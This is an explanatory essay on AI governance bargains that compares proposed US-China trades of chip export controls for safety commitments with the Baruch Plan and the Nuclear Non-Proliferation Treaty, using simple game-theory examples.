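# The Grand Bargain in AI Governance: Trading National-Security Concessions for Safety Commitments

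## What each side would give and get

A grand bargain in AI governance is a package deal in which one party gives up something it values for its security and the other accepts limits on dangerous AI. The parties may be two states, in practice the United States and China, or a state and the companies that develop AI inside its borders. The first party makes a national-security concession. A state might give up chips, secrecy or a technical lead, and a company might let the military use its models. In return, the other party makes a safety commitment, which is a promise to limit, test, report on or delay AI work to prevent serious harm. The term "grand bargain" takes its arms-control sense from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

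A package deal can succeed even when each of its parts would fail alone. Washington has little reason to sell China better chips or Beijing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres without getting something in return, but each might agree if the other did. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) used the economic theory of exchange to argue that linking issues can help states complete more agreements that benefit both sides. But they thought that in most of the famous linkages of their day, a country was using its strength on one issue to get its way on another. Proposals about AI include a good deal of both kinds of linkage.

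### Why the talk is usually about chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems at the forefront of capabilities. Developers train these systems by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised processors called AI chips. This processing power is called compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) notes that a lab has to divide its chips, data centres and electricity among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. Training produces model weights, which *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) describes as the numbers that encode a trained model. A thief who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, and a developer who publishes them ("open weights") cannot take them back.

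Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of goods, software or services to foreign buyers. In 2022, the US government began to limit what Chinese buyers could get, citing national security, and the limits cover the strongest AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

Chips became the usual thing to bargain with because inspectors can count them and very few firms can make them. When O'Keefe wrote, TSMC in Taiwan fabricated 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands was the only company that made the lithography machines needed to produce them. The United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. A handful of governments can therefore shut a country out and let it back in gradually, one licence or one chip generation at a time, whereas a technical lead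 is much harder to hand over in stages. O'Keefe compares this power to exclude with the control of highly enriched uranium, though he concedes that chips have far more harmless uses.

Access to American chips has lost some of its value as a concession. US prosecutors have pursued several large smuggling cases, and American lawmakers claim that Chinese firms get around the export rules by renting computing power in other countries. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the best processor Chinese buyers could obtain under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said few Chinese orders were coming in. An offer of more H200s would therefore probably win little in return. Chips are also hard to recover once shipped. O'Keefe worries that a state could join an agreement, collect compute and model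 weights as its share of the benefits, and then leave with them.

### Two versions of the bargain

In a bargain between states, the United States could loosen its chip controls, slow its own developers and give up part of its lead, or open its data centres to inspection. China could open its own sites to inspection, stop trying to catch up for a time, and stop releasing the weights of its strongest models. When a site is inspected, the host concedes some secrecy and the other side gains some assurance.

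In return, each state would get limits on what the other builds. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a fairly demanding set: thresholds on training compute, consolidation of AI hardware, restrictions on research, and international verification that each party keeps its promises. As a gentler start, it suggests that the two governments tell each other where their major data centres are and what their systems can do. Other possible commitments are tests before release, reports of serious incidents, and agreed pauses.

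The journalist Sebastian Mallaby outlined one such trade in a May 2026 interview with The Wire China. Both governments would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and China would stop releasing powerful models with open weights. If the deal needed a "sweetener", Washington could loosen its chip controls, though Mallaby would not drop them unilaterally.

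Many people who want talks with China reject this trade. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls it "chips for safety" and wants Washington to reject it, as it did in 2024. That year, the Americans brought technical experts to a meeting in Geneva, while China sent foreign-policy officials who hoped to get export controls lifted. Singer wants the two governments to discuss only how to test models for extreme risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also exclude export controls from negotiation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) goes further and pairs safety-only talks with tighter controls, arguing that Beijing mostly wants dialogue as a way to get technology.

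Much of this disagreement is about how much the chip controls are worth. Mallaby thinks they have given the United States a lead of about six months and little else, so it would lose little by trading them away. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whose objections Mallaby relays, expects the chip shortage to hurt China more as AI needs more compute, so that the American lead grows. If McGuire is right, the United States would be giving up a great deal in return for a promise.

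In a bargain with its own AI developers, a state can offer energy for data centres, visas for foreign researchers and protection from espionage. Buchanan and Collins want Washington to trade roughly these things for help in bringing AI into national security. In a bargain about safety, the state would instead ask the companies for tests, incident reports, outside auditors, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging the development of frontier AI. A government can also pass a law to bind its companies, whereas no authority stands above Washington and Beijing to enforce what they promise each other.

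The two versions depend on each other. Washington cannot deliver a pause to Beijing unless American companies pause. Foreign observers also don't always separate the companies from the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that Chinese military researchers saw the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as connected with those of the United States more broadly.

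### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race or show restraint. The numbers below show how well each state does, in arbitrary units, with A's result first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bharath Reddy, in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026), finds the same problem among companies, where a lab that delays a product for safety reasons may give its competitors the advantage.

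Suppose the two states sign a deal to restrain themselves, and let *d* be the probability that B detects a secret violation by A in time to respond. If B does, A suffers a penalty *P*. Cheating is worth 4 − *dP* to A on average and keeping the deal is worth 3, so A does better by keeping the deal when *dP* is greater than 1. A penalty of 2, for example, deters cheating only if *d* is greater than one half.

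B can penalize A by going back to racing, without imposing a fine or a sanction. If B finds out in time to do this, A's payoff drops from 4 to 2, a penalty of 2. The threat is believable because B would rather race and get 2 than sit still and get 0.

Gan's model has the same structure but different payoffs. Undetected cheating is worth 3.2, cooperation 2.5 and an open race 1.0. Undetected cheating is therefore worth 0.7 more than cooperation and 2.2 more than an open race, so cheating is deterred when the chance of detection reaches about 32 percent (0.7 divided by 2.2). Gan chose these values for illustration, and 32 percent should not be read as a target for inspectors. At that threshold, cheating brings no gain on average, but a state that cheats anyway still goes undetected about 68 percent of the time. A government that fears even one successful breakout (a dash to the forbidden capability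 before others can respond) would want a much higher chance of detection.

Monitoring also burdens each state. In the small example, each state gains 1 when both move from racing to restraint, so neither would accept inspections whose burden on it was greater than 1.

Now suppose the two states are no longer equal. A is ahead, and a race would give A 3.5 and B only 1, while restraint would still give each of them 3. Without a transfer, A would lose 0.5 by agreeing to restraint and B would gain 2. If B transfers an amount *t* to A, A does better than it would by racing when 3 + *t* is more than 3.5, and B does better when 3 − *t* is more than 1. Any transfer between 0.5 and 2 therefore leaves both better off than racing.

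Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls an interval like this the bargaining range. In his example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon adds that payments and links to other issues can make almost any dispute divisible. Chips would serve that purpose in an AI deal.

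In the example, the follower compensates the leader, while in "chips for safety" the leader compensates the follower. The direction depends on how restraint affects the ranking. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose restraint froze the ranking and was worth 4.5 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. The follower would get 1 from racing, so the leader would have to offer it concessions worth between 0.5 and 1 to get it to sign.

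This assumes that both sides agree on the numbers, and they may not. Suppose restraint is still worth 3 to each side, but the follower believes it can catch up and so values the race at 3 instead of 1. The follower then gains nothing from restraint and will offer nothing for it, while the leader still wants more than 0.5 to stop, so no transfer works. Fearon observes more generally that when both sides are optimistic about winning, they can fail to see a range of deals acceptable to both. Something like this may already be happening. McGuire expects the American lead to widen but also says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026).

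Treating each state as a single player hides domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon remarks that the two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but no one at home would have accepted it. A president who wanted to trade chips for safety would face a Congress that is considering a bipartisan bill to curb China's remote access to Nvidia chips. On the Chinese side, Mallaby's translator warned him that the Communist Party has little interest in anything except acceleration.

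The size of the risk can also change what kind of game the two states are playing. Suppose a state that races alone gets 4 if it keeps control of its own AI and 0 if it loses control. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent values racing alone at 3.6, which is more than the 3 for shared restraint, so it is tempted to cheat. At 30 percent the value falls to 2.8, and the government is better off holding back as long as the other side does too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is this second type of game, a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to restrain itself if it is confident enough that the other will. Verification could then be far from perfect and still be sufficient. But both governments have to see the danger that way, and US President Donald Trump has called the broader alarm about AI a "hoax", as The Tribune's *AI rules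 cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes.

### Hotlines and pledges

Some agreements require much less than a bargain does. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow let the two governments talk in a crisis but did not limit any weapons. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to form in September 2026 is similar. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary and non-binding step that makes rivals less opaque to each other, and notes that it has no means of verification or enforcement and does not change the balance of AI power. A hotline may prevent an accidental war, but it leaves each side as tempted to race as before.

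Even a hotline would require both governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and when to call. The Tribune observes that nobody has settled either question, whereas Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, suggested to VOA that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could trigger a call. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events.

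A party that makes a one-sided pledge asks for nothing in return. Reddy reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made such a pledge at the United Nations in September 2026, when he said his company would slow development. In the payoff table, a party that holds back while the other races gets 0, the worst outcome, and the one that races gets 4. *Demonstrating Restraint* responds to the complaint that American restraint is an undue concession by saying that the restraint is meant to benefit the United States. That answer is weak if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because the other side will race to get the 4. It is much stronger in a trust dilemma, where a rival that already wants to hold back may only need a reason to believe that it would not be alone.

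## The Baruch Plan of 1946: the bomb in exchange for inspection

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if every country accepted international control of the materials and plants needed to make them. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, known as the Baruch Plan, and tested its own bomb three years later. The case matters for AI because influential people in a state with a monopoly on a dangerous technology have seldom seriously considered giving it up, as *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out.

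In Moscow in December 1945, the Americans, British and Soviets agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Americans wanted the commission to proceed in stages, completing each before starting the next. The Soviets accepted this mainly in exchange for tying the commission closely to the UN Security Council, where they had a veto.

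### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired the committee that prepared the American position. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led its technical advisers, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The advisers finished their report in March 1946.

The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. Reactors and bombs need the same raw materials and most of the same processing, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to work out what its owners intended. The advisers proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and the plants that could produce bomb fuel. Governments would keep only "safe" work, such as running power reactors on fuel the authority supplied. A country caught refining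 uranium by itself would then be in violation, whatever its reasons.

The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would have a commanding share if the arrangement collapsed. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but the advisers estimated that it would then need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. Lilienthal granted that the plan was only a warning device. Its purpose was to make a breakout slow and obvious enough for other countries to respond, with conventional war if necessary.

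The scheme relied partly on "denaturing" reactor fuel. The advisers believed that mixing in another isotope would leave the fuel good for power but very hard to use in a bomb, though they admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse the process. Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that nobody has made it work since. Without denaturing, safe work was much harder to distinguish from dangerous work than the report assumed.

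### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. He presented the result on 14 June 1946 and told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Mining executives had lobbied Baruch against international ownership of mines, and under his version the authority would license and inspect mines without necessarily owning them. His larger change was to add punishment. A state that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the sanctions as unworkable.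 Baruch replied that a warning of perhaps three months to a year was too little protection, and Truman sided with him.

From Moscow's point of view, Baruch was keeping the stages, which Washington had wanted in the December trade, while asking the Soviets to give back what they had received in return.

In return, once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs, destroy the ones it had and give the authority what it knew about making them. Baruch never said how anyone would know when the system was working, and the American delegation did not define that point in the years of talks that followed.

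### Gromyko's reply and the vote

On 19 June, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with a proposal that reversed the order of the steps. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Meanwhile, one committee would study the exchange of scientific information and another would study how to make states comply. The proposal also kept the veto.

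Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so the burden of the first step fell entirely on it. The Soviets conceded that an agreement on controls was not guaranteed to follow the ban. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow expected a refusal and made the proposal for its propaganda value, and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

In December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, the Soviet abstention had the effect of a veto. Baruch resigned, and the talks went on until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

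### Who would go first

Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic weapons. They disagreed about the order in which each would hand over what it had promised, and each government's plan required the other to take the first irreversible risk.

Under the American plan, the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as one of the hawkish features of Baruch's version, though Wu shows that Lilienthal's advisers had already called the survey an essential first step. In either version, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners where its deposits were while the United States still had its bombs and was free to make more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted to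 see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have withdrawn after the survey with very little loss.

American officials also worried about losing their military advantage. The US Army had sent home nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Vannevar Bush, a science adviser on Acheson's committee, argued that if the United States gave up its nuclear monopoly in one step, the Soviets would have the stronger military. In July, Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

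The usual remedy for this kind of problem is to divide the exchange into small pieces. Suppose each side must hand over something worth 10. A side that hands over everything first risks losing all 10. If they swap in ten equal rounds, neither risks more than 1 at a time, and either can stop if the other cheats.

The United States could have carried out its side of the trade in stages, since a country can scrap its bombs one at a time, or halt production and restart it later. The Soviet side was much harder to divide. American planners had great difficulty choosing targets for an air attack on the Soviet Union because they lacked intelligence, and a list of Soviet mines and plants would have supplied much of it. The Soviets could not take the list back once they had handed it over. The United States could therefore have reversed most of the stages in the American plan, while the Soviet Union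 could have reversed few of them.

Washington could have offered a fairer sequence by stopping bomb production on the day the survey began. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, attacked the plan for allowing American production to continue through most of the transition. Acheson had expressly left the date of a halt to the president, and Baruch did not offer an early one. An early halt would have removed a reasonable complaint with little disadvantage to the United States. But the Soviets would have wanted to verify it, which would have meant letting them into American plants and perhaps revealing how few bombs there were (about seven in January 1946).

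Somebody also had to decide when each stage was complete. The commission's majority wanted the commission itself to decide, but the Soviets had just been on the losing side of a ten-to-two split there. Reversible steps might have made the offer more credible, but I doubt they could have produced a treaty while one side had all the weapons and most of the votes.

### Why it failed

Some historians blame the Americans for making an offer they did not mean. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda. They also report a broad view among historians that Baruch's team did not try harder because it was content with no deal and expected the United States to remain dominant for decades without one. That expectation came largely from General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, who usually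 said that the Soviets would need twenty years. His estimate relied on a secret American effort to corner the world's uranium, so few people could question it. In 1944, Bush and James Conant, another science adviser, had come much closer by estimating that other countries could catch up within four years.

The charge of insincerity does not fit everyone involved. Lilienthal's advisers seem to have believed in their plan. Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that a future treaty on international control would override conflicting parts of the act, which suggests that it did not consider the offer a bluff.

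The evidence about Stalin casts more doubt on whether a deal was possible. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, including David Holloway, find that he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. A recollection that late deserves some caution, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written less about the Soviet side. But Stalin's programme continued throughout the talks, which is consistent with Gromyko's account.

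In 1946 the Soviet programme was still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. It had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a scientist who had come to the American project from Britain, and from the Smyth Report, a technical history of the bomb that the US government had published in August 1945. Wu accepts the official view that the report contained too little to aid a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe disagree, and note that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring eroded much of the American support for international control, although historians disagree about how far espionage changed US policy.

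Soviet mistrust of inspection would have been a serious obstacle even under a different leader. Gromyko told the commission that the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty. The Soviets later offered periodic visits to declared sites but said almost nothing about how to find hidden ones. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. Inspection was also a military risk for the Soviets, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, and inspectors would have found the targets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given Washington enough information without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow.

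The veto took up much of the debate, but it was probably the least important reason the plan failed. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a major power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to retreat. Even if he had retreated, the disputes over stages and inspection would have remained.

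Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that each of several causes was enough to produce it. That seems right, although the causes also reinforced one another. Stalin believed the Americans would keep their bombs, which gave him a reason to build his own. The Americans, in turn, had more reason to keep theirs because he refused to open his country.

### What carries over to AI

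Zaidi and Dafoe studied the plan to find lessons for later technologies, including AI, and were struck by how far such a radical proposal got. Fear of the bomb and the recent experience of war made it respectable, and even officials who thought mainly in terms of national power supported it. Their support was useful but weak, and it disappeared as relations with Moscow worsened. Secrecy made the policy worse. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe do not think that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, or rough military equality between the two powers.

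They also warn that this is a single case, and that the reasoning of the people involved is more informative than the outcome. A more limited form of international inspection came later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Several of the differences they list make an AI bargain harder. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but the dangers of AI may not be as visible before governments have to act. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than most AI work. Extra nuclear weapons add less once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful.

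Another difference is who owns the technology. In 1946, the US government controlled the bomb project, and Congress put the country's fissionable material under government ownership that summer. Truman could offer the bombs because his government owned them. AI is mostly in private hands. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) notes that by 2022 private industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index was tracking. The mine owners who got Baruch to soften the proposal for international ownership had a much smaller stake in uranium than AI companies have in their models.

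The lead is also smaller now, which may help. The United States had a monopoly in 1946, so the two sides had nothing similar to exchange. Today the trailing country is between months and a year or two behind, and both countries have large data centres and advanced models. They could exchange lists of their sites on the same day, or pause the same kind of training together, so that neither would have to go first. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a similar balance would have made a symmetric bargain easier to find in 1946.

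American officials in 1946 thought they could let the talks fail and still be ahead for many years, but a government with a six-month lead in AI could lose all of it while waiting for the other side to complete the first stage.

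## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the AI proposals modelled on it

The Baruch Plan required the only nuclear power to disarm. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, let the states that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. The other members agreed not to acquire them in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of future disarmament. Two proposals from 2024 would create a similar arrangement for AI, with advanced chips in place of uranium.

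### The exchange, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available in full from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, sorts its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

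Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help other states make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to accept such weapons, build them or seek help building them.

Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states, but not the nuclear-weapon states, to accept "safeguards", a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The IAEA is older than the treaty and came out of President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Bunn (2003), in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, describes its two jobs as helping countries with peaceful nuclear programmes and making sure that they do not build weapons. Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material or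 specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. The AI proposals borrow more from this export rule than from any other part of the treaty.

Article IV contains the main benefit. Members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all undertake to help with the exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

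The non-nuclear-weapon states had to deliver their side of the bargain first. A founding member without nuclear weapons had to start negotiating its safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring it into effect within 18 months of starting, so inspectors could be at work in about two years. Article VI has no deadline, inspections or penalties. The non-nuclear-weapon states had two ways of protecting themselves if the others failed to follow. The members would decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty, and any member could leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its "supreme interests" in jeopardy.

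### Who joined, who stayed out and who left

The treaty took effect in March 1970 with 46 members. It now has 190, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A secret Defense Department memorandum had just named eight that could probably make them within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. China, India and Israel built nuclear weapons, and the other five joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without them. Nine countries are known to have nuclear weapons today, although the IAEA thinks nearly 30 could build them. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the institutions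 around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

Other factors deserve some of the credit. American pressure ended Taiwan's covert programme in the 1980s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991, as apartheid rule was ending. Still, the treaty gave governments that wanted to stop a recognised way to do so and inspectors who could confirm that they had.

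The treaty's inspections were weaker than they first appeared. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors did not discover it until after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared nuclear work, but states do not have to accept it.

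North Korea is the only member to have left. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, shortly before the IAEA declared it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. A year later it promised the United States to give up its weapons programme. That agreement collapsed in 2002, and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* records that the government ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would be out of the treaty the next day, since it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

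According to Hiroshima for Peace, the US State Department later found that North Korea had been violating Articles II and III when it made this announcement. North Korea exploded its first bomb in 2006. By November 2021 it had carried out six tests and had an estimated 40 to 50 warheads, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. North Korea had moved closer to a bomb while it was a member of the treaty, and the other members could do little about it after it left. At their 2005 conference, they considered how to stop a departing state from using technology it had acquired as a member.

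### The complaint about Article VI

The non-nuclear-weapon states had the most leverage in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. Many developing countries were disappointed with progress on disarmament and feared that an indefinite extension would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals for ever. They still agreed to one, in exchange for a stronger system of reviews and a list of goals, including a nuclear test ban and talks on ending the production of bomb material. Arab states, which objected to Israel staying outside the treaty, got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

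The 1995 extension was a poor trade for the non-nuclear-weapon states, because it was permanent and the goals they got in return had no means of enforcement. The test ban is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, and the Middle East zone has not been created. Since the treaty no longer expires, the non-nuclear-weapon states cannot use its renewal as a bargaining tool. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which the five nuclear-weapon states oppose.

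The five nuclear-weapon states have taken some steps to honour Article VI. Washington and Moscow eliminated a whole category of missiles under a 1987 treaty and later cut their long-range forces, and New START limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. But the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) gives a total of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 percent of them American or Russian.

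The treaty's members meet every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate dispute was over Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that each of the three failures came from deadlock over a single regional issue, and that review conferences should not focus on such issues.

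The dispute over Iran explains why there was no final document, but not why the draft was so weak. The five nuclear-weapon states had already forced the removal of language calling on them to start disarmament negotiations, and even of milder requests for transparency, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, also thinks that blaming Iran hid the draft's other shortcomings. BASIC's essay *A Broken Bargain?* describes the underlying problem as a lack of reciprocity, in which the nuclear-weapon states treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate duties and press only for the one that binds others. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful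 uses.

### Security guarantees and supplier controls

Almost every member has stayed in the treaty even though its central promise has been kept so poorly. One reason is that a country that gives up the bomb gains a good deal if its neighbours do too, whatever the five recognised nuclear-weapon states decide about their own arsenals.

Governments also added security guarantees, which the treaty's articles do not contain. In April 1995, a month before the members extended the treaty, the UN Security Council acknowledged pledges by the five nuclear-weapon states not to use nuclear weapons against members that had none. Some countries have a stronger guarantee called extended deterrence, in which a nuclear-armed ally promises to protect them with its own weapons. This reduces the protected country's need for a bomb but gives its ally another reason to keep an arsenal. France announced an expanded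 arrangement with eight European partners less than two months before the 2026 conference. Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe how the conference's drafters reduced a paragraph on these arrangements to a vague acknowledgement and then deleted it.

Suppliers, meanwhile, made the export rule in Article III specific enough for customs officials to apply. In 1974, the IAEA published a "trigger list" drawn up by a group of exporters called the Zangger Committee. It names the items that a country may sell only if the buyer accepts safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary association of exporting states, issued common guidelines in 1978.

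The suppliers could also undermine the bargain. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and never joined the treaty, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow nuclear trade with India. Other countries had renounced the bomb partly to get this kind of trade, and India got it without doing so.

### O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace"

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, published a proposal in July 2024 whose name echoes Eisenhower's speech. Its members would make three commitments.

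Each government would first regulate frontier AI at home, holding the developers in its territory to common safety standards. These standards would cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of control over AI agents. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If they found none, the model would fall outside the agreement, and each country could decide how to treat it. Governments would identify which developers to regulate by monitoring who uses the most computing power.

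The countries that stand to gain most from AI would also have to share the benefits, by contributing to programmes for countries that would otherwise gain little, especially in the Global South. This is partly compensation for the burdens of regulation, which a poor country might otherwise see no reason to accept. The benefits could include subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to decide what they would find attractive, and admits that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short.

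Finally, members would coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the other two commitments. Their main tool would be export controls on chips, which they could extend to cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. O'Keefe compares the early form of this arrangement to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls during the Cold War.

The United States and its democratic allies in Europe and Asia would form the core of the agreement, because they control the chip supply, but most states that accepted the whole package could join. A central organisation would write the standards and national governments would enforce them. Inspectors from the organisation and officials from other member states would check compliance. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models, which states that never joined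 would also be denied.

O'Keefe concedes that the arrangement works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that buys or builds frontier AI for its own security agencies would have to restrain itself. The NPT avoided this difficulty by exempting the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states from inspection, but an AI agreement with the same exemption would leave some of the most dangerous systems uninspected.

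### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a more detailed version. Governments would regulate large training runs at home, starting at around 10²⁶ operations. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would harmonise these national rules, check that states applied them and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would give states an incentive to take part.

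It adapts the export rule in Article III. Members would agree to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found in compliance with its standards. To start, the agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control the supply chain. Other countries could join by adopting the agency's standards and tracking their own chips.

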